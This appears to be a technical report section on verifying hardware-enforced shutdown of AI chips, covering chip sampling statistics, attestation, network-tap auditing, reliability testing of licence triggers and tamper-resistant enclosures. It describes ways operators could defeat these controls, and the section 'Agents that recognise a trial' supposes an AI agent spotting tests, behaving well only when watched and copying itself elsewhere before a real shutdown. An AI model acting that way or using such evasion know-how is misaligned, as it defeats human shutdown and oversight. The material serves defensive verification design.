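The sample size depends on how the attacker works. Someone who alters the plans before production changes every chip, so photographing a few would be enough if the change is visible. Someone who slips altered chips into a shipment may change only a small share. If 1% of a very large shipment is altered and the laboratory picks *n* chips at random, the chance of missing them all is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence of catching at least one, this has to be no more than 5%:

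*0.99<sup>298</sup> ≈ 5.004%, which is just too high*

*0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 4.95%*

The laboratory therefore needs 299 chips, assuming that imaging never misses an alteration. If imaging detects an altered chip with probability *d*, the chance of finding nothing becomes (1 − 0.01*d*)<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Chance that imaging detects an altered chip | Chips needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
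| 92.5% (37 of 40, the overall rate in 2023) | 323 |
| 50% (3 of 6, replaced cells at 28 nm in 2023) | 598 |
| 10% | 2,995 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

The middle rows apply only if misses are random, as when dust covers part of an image. If every altered chip contains the same invisible swap, the true detection rate is zero, and destroying 598 chips provides no more evidence than destroying one. The laboratory should therefore deal with look-alike cells before paying for a larger sample.

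If 1% of chips were altered, the rented hall would have ten altered chips among its 1,000. A group this small needs a slightly smaller sample, but even with perfect imaging the laboratory would have to destroy 258 chips, more than a quarter of the hall. It makes more sense to sample the manufacturer's whole output and share the result among many customers. In a production run of 100,000 chips, a sample of 299 is only 0.3%. The laboratory has to choose the chips itself, because a supplier who knew which ones it would take could make sure they were unaltered.

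### Checking that every device is covered

Even if the sample is clean, nearly 1% of the chips could still be altered. That could be nine chips in the rented hall, which may be enough to run the agent. The laboratory therefore also needs a nondestructive check that it can apply to every device.

The laboratory can start with the manufacturer's list of serial numbers, follow the chips through delivery, and open every cabinet to count them. Each chip should then sign a fresh nonce with its own key. The laboratory should test all the chips at the same time, because otherwise staff could move an approved chip to another slot and have it respond twice. Inspectors also have to look for processors that are not on the list, because even a mechanism that works perfectly on every listed chip cannot shut down chips that lack it.

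*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that if a security processor is added to AI chips after manufacture, an attacker could divert some chips before they receive it. Building the processor into the AI chip itself makes this harder. If the processor is separate, the laboratory should compare the number of AI chips the factory made with the number that received one.

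Timed memory tests could add evidence. Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes filling a device's memory with random data and then requiring the device to return randomly chosen pieces of it within a deadline. A device that passes has no room left for a hidden program. Reading the device's own memory takes roughly a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a slow response suggests that the data is stored elsewhere. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a tester on the network can reliably tell one server's memory from another's.

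A complete count describes the hall on one day, and preventing later tampering requires other measures.

### Why attestation alone is circular

In attestation, each chip signs a report of its own firmware. This report is useful evidence when the operator may be dishonest, and it may make much of this work unnecessary. It is much weaker evidence if the laboratory also distrusts the manufacturer, which designed the reporting circuit, installed the secret used to sign the report, and supplied the list of genuine keys.

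If the manufacturer kept a hidden copy of each chip's secret, it could calculate the key that goes with the approved firmware and sign a convincing report for a chip running different firmware. Having the chip attest to its own reporting circuit wouldn't help, because a compromised circuit could sign that report too, so the laboratory would still have to trust the manufacturer.

Inspectors need evidence from outside the chip to avoid circular reasoning. The imaging described above provides it, but only for a sample of chips, because chips that have been ground down for inspection can't go back into service. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for three decades. A review that Cankaya quotes concluded that there is "no accepted method for proving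 the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics.

Attestation is also passive. Aliaj and colleagues observe that malicious software controlling a device can discard a request for a report. The missing report may alert the regulator, but it doesn't stop the chip, so a trigger has to refuse the next licence when a report is missing.

### Processors that have to agree

If no single chip is trustworthy enough, the hall could use several from different makers. Suppose three security processors must approve every licence, and each has a 1% chance of containing a bypass known to the attacker. If the three are independent, the chance that all three contain one is one in a million. If they share signature-checking code with a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, the overall risk rises to about one in a thousand, so independently written software matters as much as separate factories.

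The component that combines the three processors' answers could also be the weak point. To avoid adding another complex chip, a builder could give each processor its own switch on the same power line, so that current flows only when all three are closed. An inspector can check a switch far more easily than a processor. This design is less reliable, though. If each processor has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails and stops the hall is about 3%.

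Engineers have little experience with truly different processors. Cankaya describes a research prototype meant to distribute work among diverse processors, but its builders used 30 identical cores on a single chip.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture, offer another way to reduce reliance on the factory. The factory doesn't know which part of an FPGA will check licences, so it would struggle to plant a trojan in the right place, especially if the laboratory chose the layout at random. The laboratory could also load the exact circuit it had proved correct.

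The factory still makes the part of an FPGA that loads its configuration, and an attacker who could change the configuration later would undo the inspection. FPGAs are also slower and less efficient than purpose-built chips, so they suit the small licence check better than the AI work. Cankaya would not let either of two rival states rely on an FPGA it had not made itself, so in the resulting design each side trusts only its own hardware.

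### MIRI's low-trust system

Cankaya's system leaves the AI chips alone and watches the cables around them. It is meant to work with existing AI hardware and ordinary parts, so that states could install it within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. It works as follows:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers.
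2. The taps compute a hash of each piece of traffic, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to put the matching data into a sealed room of computers inside the data centre.
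5. At least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the hashes, repeat the AI work and decide whether it followed the rules.
6. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

The operator and the verifier need to inspect only the simplest parts together. A fibre splitter, for example, is little more than two strands of glass fused together, and a microscope can show whether anyone has added to it. Splitters let both sides see everything a tap sends out, so the operator can recompute each hash and confirm that the verifier's device is not leaking secrets. One-way optical links keep data from flowing back.

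The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chips. If 300 randomly chosen pieces of work all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than about 1% broke the rules, whether the data centre did a million or a billion that day. If 3,000 pass, the limit falls to 0.1%. Unlike imaging, these checks destroy nothing, so the verifier can repeat them every day.

But the system only verifies what has already run and cannot stop anything. A sample of 300 would almost certainly miss a single forbidden session among a million, and the verifier would learn of any violation it did catch only after the fact. The system deters a cheat who fears discovery, such as the covert project in the requirement, but not a state willing to expel the inspectors. For the rented hall, the regulator could renew licences only after clean audits, but this would still require chips or power switches that enforce the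 licences.

The design is also unfinished. Cankaya calls it a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. The design depends on guards or cameras watching the equipment, and on blocking hidden channels such as radio signals and fluctuations in the power line. One important component removes hidden messages from network traffic, and nobody has yet built the tamper-resistant version of it.

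### Inspecting without exposing secrets

A manufacturer will not give its newest chip design to a foreign laboratory, and an AI company will not give up its weights. The laboratory can still inspect the mechanism if it limits what it needs to see.

For chip designs, the simplest approach is to keep the security part separate and publish only that. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests dedicated blocks that outsiders can audit while the rest of the chip stays proprietary. The laboratory also needs to see the block's connections to the rest of the chip to confirm that no route bypasses it. The thousands of scattered locks in Petrie's 2025 design are harder to remove than a single block, but they are also harder to inspect, because checking that several of them control each route means examining most of the layout. Inspectors might have to do that at the manufacturer's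 site, on computers they can't take away.

Photographs of chips reveal secrets, but comparing them with the design doesn't require the full plans. The Bochum researchers published their images with anonymised layouts, and Dorschel and colleagues could still find the altered cells. A manufacturer and a laboratory could run such a comparison on a jointly controlled computer that reports only the locations of mismatches.

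A laboratory can inspect a licence check without the model's weights, because the check works the same way whatever the chip is computing. If the laboratory also wants to confirm which model is running, the operator can give it a hash of the weights in advance. The hash commits the operator to one version without revealing the weights, and the sealed computers can later check that the running model matches.

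Nuclear inspectors use a similar method called an information barrier. In one such system, CIVET, equipment that both sides can examine analyses sensitive measurements of a warhead and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. Even this can leak information, because a device could be rigged to send one bit by failing. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

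Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else about its private inputs, could eventually replace the sealed room. They are still slow. In one published test, proving a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, and three could complete a sample of 300 in just under a day. Cankaya calculates that a data centre with 200,000 chips could use 100 of them for proofs and, after a day with no failures, rule out a violation rate above 0.028% of requests. These proofs would keep the weights private, but most current versions still require the operator to reveal the model's architecture.

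## Testing that the trigger fires

A laboratory that has inspected the design and counted the chips knows what the shutdown trigger should do, but not whether it will work. A meter can stick, and staff can forget to switch a check back on after maintenance. Emergency shutdown systems in refineries and nuclear plants pose the same problem, because they may sit idle for years and then have to work on the first attempt. Engineers there test the systems periodically by firing them, and calculate a probability of failure from the results.

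### Hidden faults and failure on demand

Much of that arithmetic comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. For systems that people rarely need, its main measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system doesn't work in an emergency. The standard defines four safety integrity levels. Level 1 allows a probability between 1% and 10%, and each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between 0.001% and 0.01%.

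The most dangerous faults are the ones nobody notices. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010) is a handbook for a method widely used in the Norwegian oil industry. It distinguishes faults that cause a false stop, which staff usually notice at once, from faults that stay hidden until a test or a real emergency. The same fault can be either kind, depending on the design. For example, a loss of hydraulic pressure is dangerous if a valve needs the pressure to close, but safe if the valve needs it to stay open.

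If the line to the regulator breaks in the rented hall, the fault stays hidden in a stop-on-signal design. In a dead-man design, the break soon halts the chips, so the staff find it. A dead-man switch can still have hidden faults, such as a meter that no longer counts down or a signature check that accepts any signature.

Suppose the hall's licence mechanism develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, and the laboratory runs a trial firing every year and repairs whatever it finds. A fault can appear at any time between trials, so on average it has been there for six months when a trial reveals it. The mechanism is therefore out of order for about six months in every ten years:

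*fault rate × test interval / 2 = 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 5%*

With monthly trials the result is:

*0.1 × (1/12) / 2 ≈ 0.4%*

Both figures are averages. With yearly trials, the probability of failure is close to zero just after a successful trial and almost 10% just before the next, so a trigger whose average probability of failure meets a 5% limit exceeds that limit for half the year.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, restricts the formula to systems that face at most one real demand a year and at most two real demands per test. The formula therefore suits a shutdown of the whole hall but not the pausing of single sessions, which might happen 100 times a day and would expose a fault within hours.

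Hauge and colleagues report that manufacturers often predict fault rates a tenth or less of those seen in operation, partly because they leave out mistakes in installation and use. If the manufacturer claimed one hidden fault in 100 years and the true rate was one in 10 years, the laboratory would calculate 0.5% instead of 5%.

### A second way to stop

The regulator could add a circuit breaker that cuts the hall's power unless permission keeps arriving. Either the breaker or the licence mechanism could then stop the agent on its own. If the breaker also develops a hidden fault once in ten years, each mechanism has a 5% chance of failing when needed. Multiplying the two to get a 0.25% chance that both fail is valid only if a fault in one doesn't change the chance that the other is faulty at the same time.

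That figure is too low even if the faults are unrelated, because both channels are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the next trial. The correct average is 0.33%. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, attribute the difference to how long each channel is out of order. When both fail between trials, the earlier failure lasts half the interval on average and the later one a third.

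Shared faults matter more. Both channels might take the time from the same clock, or the same technician might wire both incorrectly. If 10% of each channel's faults disable the other as well, each has 0.09 faults of its own a year, and the two share another 0.01. With yearly trials:

*separate faults in both channels = 0.09<sup>2</sup> / 3 ≈ 0.27%*

*one shared fault = 0.01 / 2 = 0.5%*

*total ≈ 0.8%*

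Nearly two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, and more frequent testing increases that share:

| Design | Failure on demand with yearly trials | Failure on demand with monthly trials |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5% | 0.4% |
| Two channels, no shared faults | 0.33% | 0.002% |
| Two channels, 10% of faults shared | 0.8% | 0.04% |

With monthly trials, about 96% of the risk in the bottom row comes from shared faults. A third channel with the same clock would add little protection, whereas giving the breaker its own clock would reduce the risk from shared faults.

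Real systems show the same pattern. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop presentation on the standard, gives the example of a pair of shut-off valves in which 10% of faults are shared. Those shared faults account for roughly nine-tenths of the pair's failure probability, which is about 0.1%. The presentation also says that engineers typically choose the most cautious percentage for shared faults without evaluating it properly. For the hall, the laboratory could start by listing everything the two channels share, including clocks, software, technicians and signing keys. If one stolen key can renew permission for both channels, the breaker doesn't protect against the theft of that key.

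All these figures assume that a trial finds every hidden fault. In the 61508 Association's example, the usual test of a valve finds only 85% of hidden faults, because it doesn't check for internal leaks. Similarly, a trial that withholds a licence would reveal a stuck meter but not a signature check that accepts forgeries.

Suppose trials of the single-channel design find 85% of hidden faults, and the rest remain until the operator replaces the equipment after five years:

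*yearly trials: 0.85 × 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.15 × 0.1 × 5/2 = 8%*

*monthly trials: 0.85 × 0.1 × (1/12)/2 + 0.15 × 0.1 × 5/2 ≈ 4.1%*

Switching to monthly trials would now only halve the risk, instead of cutting it by a factor of 12. The laboratory would do better to broaden each trial, for example by also sending the chips a forged licence, an old one and one meant for another chip, to confirm that they reject all three.

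### How many clean trials support a claim

The interval formula covers faults that appear over time. A programming mistake is there from the first day, and the same inputs set it off every time. The laboratory therefore needs enough trials to estimate how often a real shutdown would run into one.

The calculation is the same as for sampling chips, so 299 clean, independent trials support a claim of less than 1% failure at 95% confidence. For a claim of less than 0.1%, the laboratory needs 2,995, because a trigger that failed 0.1% of the time would then have less than a 5% chance of passing them all:

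*0.999<sup>2,994</sup> ≈ 5.001%, which is just too high*

*0.999<sup>2,995</sup> ≈ 4.996%*

A good rule of thumb is that the upper limit on the failure probability is three divided by the number of clean trials.

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes how engineers applied this method at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. They ran the computerised protection system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that it would fail in at most 0.1% of emergencies. That claim requires at least 4,603 trials without a failure. If a trial fails, the usual response in the nuclear industry is to correct the software and start again from zero. A laboratory could instead plan to allow one failure, but it would then need 473 trials rather than 299 to support the 1% claim.

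IEC 61508 attaches five conditions to the calculation:

- The trials match the real demands in kind and frequency.
- No trial affects the result of another.
- The testers can detect every failure.
- There are more than 100 trials.
- None of them fails.

Independent trials are particularly hard to run in a data centre. If 1,000 chips with identical firmware stop at the same moment, the result is closer to one trial than to 1,000. Trials on different days can also be correlated. If they came in groups of ten that always passed or failed together, 300 clean trials would count as only 30, and the upper bound on the failure probability would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

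Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why test results might be correlated. For example, one failure can corrupt the software's memory and make the next more likely. They also find that an unbroken run of successes can justify less confidence than a run with a few failures. A perfect record may mean the trials keep repeating the same easy case. Restarting the chips between trials and varying the time, workload and network conditions makes the results more independent.

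The laboratory can also test parts of the trigger separately. At Sizewell B, engineers could get the hardware for only one component for their statistical tests. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to combine results from different parts without assuming that the parts fail independently. In a chain where every part has to work, the part with the fewest trials limits what the tests can show about the whole. Suppose the chips pass 299 trials, and the officer at the regulator responds on time in 59 surprise drills, which would take about 14 months at one a week. The tests can then show only that the whole trigger's failure probability is below about 5%, however many more trials the chips pass.

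When either of two channels can trigger a shutdown on its own, their failure-free trials can be added together. If the licence mechanism and the circuit breaker each pass 299 trials, the combined 598 support an upper limit of about 0.5% on the failure rate. Multiplying the two channels' separate 1% limits would give 0.01%, but that assumes the channels don't share a mistake.

### A surprise trial in the rented hall

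A trial firing should resemble a real refusal of permission as closely as possible. Suppose the hall's chips run on daily licences, and the operator's contract lets the laboratory stop up to five of them a day without warning. A trial could work as follows:

1. The laboratory picks five chips at random and tells only the regulator which they are. It gives the operator a hash of the list combined with a long random number, so the operator can later check that the laboratory didn't change the list.
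2. The regulator calculates when each chip should stop, counting every licence it has already issued. Petrie would let chips store several licences to avoid interruptions, so a chip could run past its current licence without any fault.
3. When the five chips request new licences, the regulator doesn't reply. The other 995 receive theirs as usual.
4. The laboratory confirms that all five stop by their deadlines. Its technician then restarts one of them and tries to run ordinary work on it, which the chip should refuse.
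5. After an hour, the regulator issues new licences. The laboratory checks that the chips work again and that nobody has left them exempt from the licence check. Hauge and colleagues list equipment left in override after maintenance as a typical human error.

This assumes the regulator knows which chip each request comes from, which the nonces from Petrie's security blocks don't show by themselves.

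The trial stops five chips for an hour each day, which uses only about 0.02% of the hall's 24,000 daily chip-hours. At that rate, the laboratory reaches 299 chip stops in 60 days, enough to put an upper limit on the share of chips that fail to stop.

These trials provide less evidence about faults that affect every chip at once, such as an error in the regulator's server that keeps sending licences after an officer has cancelled them. For such a fault, the five stops on one day count as a single trial, so 299 trials would take ten months and 2,995 would take more than eight years. To support a 0.1% claim before deployment, the laboratory would have to use a separate test cluster. With one-hour licences and a trial every hour, it could complete 2,995 trials in about 125 days, but the results would apply to daily licences only if the short ones work the same way.

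Accidental stops can add to the evidence that the trigger works. If a network fault blocks renewals and the chips halt on time, the expiry mechanism has passed an unplanned test. Hauge and colleagues advise caution with such events because they may exercise only part of the system. A network fault, for example, doesn't test the monitor that detects a forbidden connection or the officer who decides how to respond.

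### Confirming the stop without the operator's reports

The laboratory has to verify independently that the chips have stopped, because an operator that wants to pass the trial could falsify the reports. Power use, network traffic and computing challenges each provide some evidence, but each has a different weakness.

An Nvidia H100 draws about 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). If all 1,000 chips stop from full load, the hall's power draw falls by roughly 700 kilowatts, which is easy to detect. Five chips account for only 3.5 kilowatts, too little to stand out in the hall's total, so the laboratory needs meters on individual servers. In an eight-chip server, each chip accounts for an eighth of the chips' power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions a prototype of a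 separate device that takes such measurements from outside the chip.

An operator could defeat a power meter at the building's entrance by running the chips from a hidden battery while the meter showed a drop. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what such a meter records, but its model would not hold in this case because it assumes that everything between the chips and the meter, including any energy storage, passes changes in power through unaltered. Placing the meter next to the chips leaves less room to hide a battery between them.

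A network tap can show whether a server has stopped exchanging data. This is good evidence that an agent serving clients has stopped, but a chip could continue a long calculation without sending anything. The taps Cankaya proposes for AI services would surround groups of a few hundred chips, so they wouldn't reveal whether five particular chips had stopped. The laboratory could install more taps, or occasionally withhold licences from a whole group. Each tap should also send regular signed messages to show that it is working, because otherwise a broken tap would look the same as a silent server.

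In a computing challenge, the laboratory sends a chip a new problem and measures how long the answer takes. A prompt and correct answer after the deadline would be strong evidence that something is still running. No answer is much weaker evidence that the work has stopped, because the operator could discard the problem. Challenges are more useful just before the deadline, when they can establish that the chip was working. They are also more useful on chips that still have licences, because the operator can't move the agent's work onto those chips if they are busy with the laboratory's problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar kind of compute accounting, in which an operator shows that too little unexplained computing remains for a violation.

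The laboratory could also use the timed memory tests described earlier to check for a hidden copy of the agent. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes and that filling their solid-state drives takes hours, so such a test would suit a yearly trial of the whole hall better than a daily trial of five chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think operators will probably be able to get around both network taps and power sensors until researchers improve these devices considerably. However, they want to verify what the chips are computing, which is much harder than confirming that chips are idle. They also treat taps and sensors as largely independent sources of evidence, so an operator would have to get around both at once.

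Even perfect measurements don't show why a chip stopped. An operator who noticed a missing licence could switch the chip off by hand, and the trial would look successful even if the licence check didn't work, so the technician in the fourth step tries to run work on an unlicensed chip. Inspectors should watch the chip from its deadline until that attempt, so that nobody can replace or alter it.

### Triggers that work only under test

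A more determined operator could build a trigger that works only during trials. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars had turned emissions controls fully on only during tests. In the rented hall, the operator's software could let chips halt when five licences are missing, as in a trial, but activate a bypass when all 1,000 are.

Trials should be indistinguishable from real shutdowns. The regulator should use the same keys and communication lines for both, put no test marker in its messages, and vary the number of chips it shuts down from one to the entire hall. Stopping the whole hall for an hour once a year uses up only about 0.01% of its annual capacity, but every client loses service at the same time. The operator will want to choose a quiet night in advance, which would remove the surprise. A compromise would be to agree on a month and let the laboratory choose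 the hour.

Random trials still don't help against a bypass that responds to a secret signal. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The critical function routinely fails in that mode, but the engineer assessing the software may not know the mode exists, and the operating records contain no examples of it. If only one secret 128-bit value activated a bypass, no practical number of random trials would find it. The operator could let the chips pass every trial and use the bypass only when a real shutdown order came. The laboratory has to look for such a mechanism in the source code and circuits instead.

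### Agents that recognise a trial

A trial can also mislead if the agent recognises it as a test. Suppose the laboratory tests the monitor by tempting the agent to connect to an unlisted computer. If the computer's name looks invented or the task seems artificial, the agent may realise it is being tested and avoid the connection, or let the shutdown proceed without resistance. In a real shutdown, it might first try to copy itself elsewhere.

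The laboratory can make trials harder for the agent to recognise by running them during ordinary client work, basing the tempting tasks on real ones, and keeping licence expiry times out of any file the agent can read. An agent that can't distinguish a trial from a real shutdown has no reason to treat them differently. But the laboratory can't be sure the agent didn't recognise a trial, especially if the agent doesn't write down its reasoning. If trials are frequent, a capable agent could also learn to recognise them from the traces they leave, such as jobs that stop and resume an hour later.

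Trials are safer to rely on when their results don't depend on the agent's behaviour. If the licence check runs in hardware that the agent can't influence, the chip stops whether or not the agent recognises the trial. But what the monitor detects depends on what the agent does, so the laboratory should report results for the monitor and the licence check separately, and not treat successful licence-expiry trials as evidence that the monitor works.

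### Attacks that random trials miss

The clean-trial calculation assumes that shutdowns in use will resemble the trials. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the conditions must be identical, not merely similar. An attacker makes them different by looking for circumstances in which the trigger fails. Suppose a trigger fails only if the power dips at an exact moment during a licence check, which happens by chance in one shutdown in a million. The laboratory would have a 99.7% chance of missing this in 2,995 random trials, but an attacker who could time the dip could make the trigger fail whenever they wanted. Cankaya adds that attackers can practise in secret on a replica and use only the methods that work reliably.

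The remedy is to hire people to attack the trigger, starting with the assumptions its designers consider safest. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. In the rented hall, the attackers should have the same passwords, keys and physical access as the operator in the requirement. They could interfere with the clocks, power and network connections while a licence is running out.

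If a skilled team spends six weeks attacking the trigger and finds no bypass, the laboratory knows that the trigger withstood that team for that long, but it can't calculate the probability that another team would succeed. The certificate should therefore report the failure rate for ordinary shutdowns separately from the attack results, and state how much time, money and access the attackers had.

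## Keeping the operator from bypassing the trigger

The operator of the rented hall keeps the machines for years, while hired attackers hand back their passwords and keys after a few weeks. The operator's staff can open a chip, ruin it, and try again on a spare until they find a method that works. O'Gara and colleagues add that the tools for this are getting cheaper, including electron microscopes, which show a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them.

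New chip generations limit how long attackers have to bypass the trigger. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years and that a new generation arrives every two. If the manufacturer fixes the known weaknesses in each generation, attackers have to start again. This helps mainly with large training runs, because they need the newest chips, while an agent can keep running on old ones.

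The laboratory can also make it harder for the operator to practise bypassing the trigger. It can require the operator to hand over every failed chip for destruction, and check that the chips running, in storage and destroyed add up to the number delivered. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a company that wants to avoid detection would probably tamper with only a few chips, which it could report as lost. A lost chip stops running when its licence runs out, but the operator can still practise on it, so even a few losses should lead to an investigation.

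### One chip at a time, or all of them at once

Some attacks have to be repeated by hand on every chip. Suppose an attacker has to alter all 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks with an ion beam, and each alteration takes ten minutes:

*10,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 69 days of machine time per chip*

One machine would need 190 years to unlock the hall's 1,000 chips. Petrie also notes that the most common ion-beam tools can't resolve the smallest features on current AI chips, so many of the alterations would probably fail.

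Other attacks unlock every chip once somebody has done the initial work. Examples are a flaw in the firmware, a stolen signing key, or a secret that many chips share. The operator could use one of these on the whole hall in an afternoon and pass it on to other operators. The cost of any attack is:

*cost of finding the method + number of chips × cost of using it on each*

Suppose finding a way to unlock the chips costs $20 million. If using it costs $40,000 per chip, unlocking a million chips costs about $40 billion in total. At $1 per chip, the total is $21 million.

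A designer can respond to a hand attack by making it more expensive. At $40,000 per chip, the covert project with a billion dollars could unlock about 24,500 chips. To keep that number below the 10,000 that Petrie's design is meant to protect, the cost has to rise to at least $98,000 per chip. With a mass bypass, a single success removes control of every chip that shares the weakness, so the cost per chip is close to zero. A design open to a mass bypass is therefore unacceptable against that project, however strong its enclosures are.

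Attacking a single chip by hand can also lead to a mass bypass. If every chip stored the same secret, an attacker could spend a year extracting it from one chip and then use it to unlock the rest. Petrie's main design avoids this by storing only a public key. Where a chip has to hold a secret, Petrie would use a different one in every block.

Making mass bypass difficult is not always enough, though. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an attacker may need to break only one device to steal sensitive data, which would be enough to free leased weights. An agent that fits on eight chips could also escape a chip licence after eight successful manual attacks, one per chip.

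### Enclosures

An enclosure makes hand attacks slower or easier to detect. It can surround a single chip, a circuit board or a whole rack.

Tamper-evident enclosures are probably the simplest kind. Nuclear inspectors already rely on seals and continuous video, and most data centres have cameras. These methods need no battery and can be ready fairly soon, although people have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals. Suppose a hall has 1,000 sealed enclosures and inspectors check 50 at random every month. If the operator has opened 50 enclosures, one visit has a 93% chance of finding at least one of them. If it has opened only five, the chance is 23% per visit, or about 95% over a year. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every broken seal, and more visits won't help if the operator can forge the seals perfectly.

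A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that run continuously. One common type is a mesh of fine conductors in the walls, whose electrical properties change when somebody drills through it. Another type sends radio waves around the inside and detects changes in how they reflect, although tests of the prototype have used only metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and unusual temperatures.

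The sensors can respond within milliseconds. If the response is only to erase the secrets, the weights are protected but the chip may still run. A shutdown trigger needs the enclosure to disable the chip before an attacker reaches the licence check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers several ways to do this. Capacitors that destroy the circuits with a high voltage could be added to existing products. Permanent switches spread throughout the chip would be highly effective, but the manufacturer has to design them in. A heat-producing film on the chip's surface is more experimental.

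In the remaining type, the enclosure acts as a physically unclonable function (PUF). Tiny manufacturing differences give each wall unique electrical properties, which the device measures to calculate a key. Damaging the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the key. This works without a battery, but calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow for some attacks.

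The PUF stops the chip only if the key unlocks something the chip can't run without. If that is firmware shared by every chip, an employee who leaked one copy would let operators bypass the trigger on all of them. Calibration values unique to each chip would be safer, although an attacker with the manufacturer's tuning procedure might be able to measure them again. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a design that calculates the key at start-up, then uses the same circuitry as an active sensor that erases the key if somebody breaks in.

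| | Tamper-evident | Tamper-responsive | Key from the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Opening, when somebody inspects the seal or video | Any disturbance its sensors cover | Damage that changes the wall's measurements |
| Reaction time | Until the next inspection | Milliseconds | Seconds, when the device next calculates its key |
| Maintenance | Regular visits, and a new seal after each repair | Battery needed, and repairs are difficult | No battery, but repairs are difficult |
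| Cooling | Few problems, since seals can leave vents open | Heat has to cross the protected wall | Heat has to cross the protected wall |
| Operator acting in secret | Deters | Obstructs | Obstructs |
| Openly defiant operator | No effect | Stops, if the chip is disabled in time | Stops, if the chip can't run without the key |

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Enclosures have protected small security devices for decades, but those devices produce far less heat than an AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate the effect of cooling a 700-watt chip through a solid copper wall two centimetres thick. The chip has an area of 820 square millimetres, and copper conducts 401 watts per metre for each degree of difference:

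*(700 / 0.00082) × 0.02 / 401 ≈ 43 °C*

If the outside of the wall stayed at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 63 °C, which is workable. A 1,200-watt chip of the same size would reach 93 °C. A larger chip would spread the heat over more copper and run cooler. Designers could also seal a loop of liquid inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop outside, or blow air through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool.

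A larger enclosure is easier to design, because it doesn't have to fit closely around one kind of chip, but it makes repairs harder. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops, or at most about 363. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a hardware problem about once a month. If one in ten of these problems required a new part, somebody would have to open the rack about once a year, and each repair would be a chance to tamper. Builders could instead include spare chips and leave the failed ones inside.

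A larger enclosure also gives an attacker more chips per successful break-in. If breaking into an enclosure of either size costs $1 million, the cost per chip is $1 million for a single-chip enclosure but about $14,000 for one that holds the whole rack.

False alarms do the most damage when the response is permanent. If each enclosure wrongly destroys its chip once in 1,000 years, the rented hall, with its 1,000 chips, loses about one a year, and a data centre with 100,000 chips loses about two a week. A shared cause would be worse. If the cooling failed and the temperature sensors registered the heat as an attack, the hall could lose all its chips in a few minutes. A saboteur might cause this deliberately, so Petrie and colleagues require that nobody be able to trigger the tamper response on many chips at once. The laboratory should test the sensors against power cuts, cooling failures and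 rough handling as well as drilling.

### The record so far

The main public test of these enclosures is FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that store cryptographic keys. In April 2025, only four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, held its highest rating, Level 4, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. This is encouraging, but their makers publish little about how the protection works, and an intelligence agency that had broken one would be unlikely to announce it.

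In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* said that states probably could, at an unknown cost per device. That cost is the most important missing figure for a shutdown trigger because it determines how many chips a state could afford to unlock.

A team at the University of Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM device, the 4758, by exploiting its software without breaching the enclosure. A laboratory that tests only the enclosure would miss a weakness like this.

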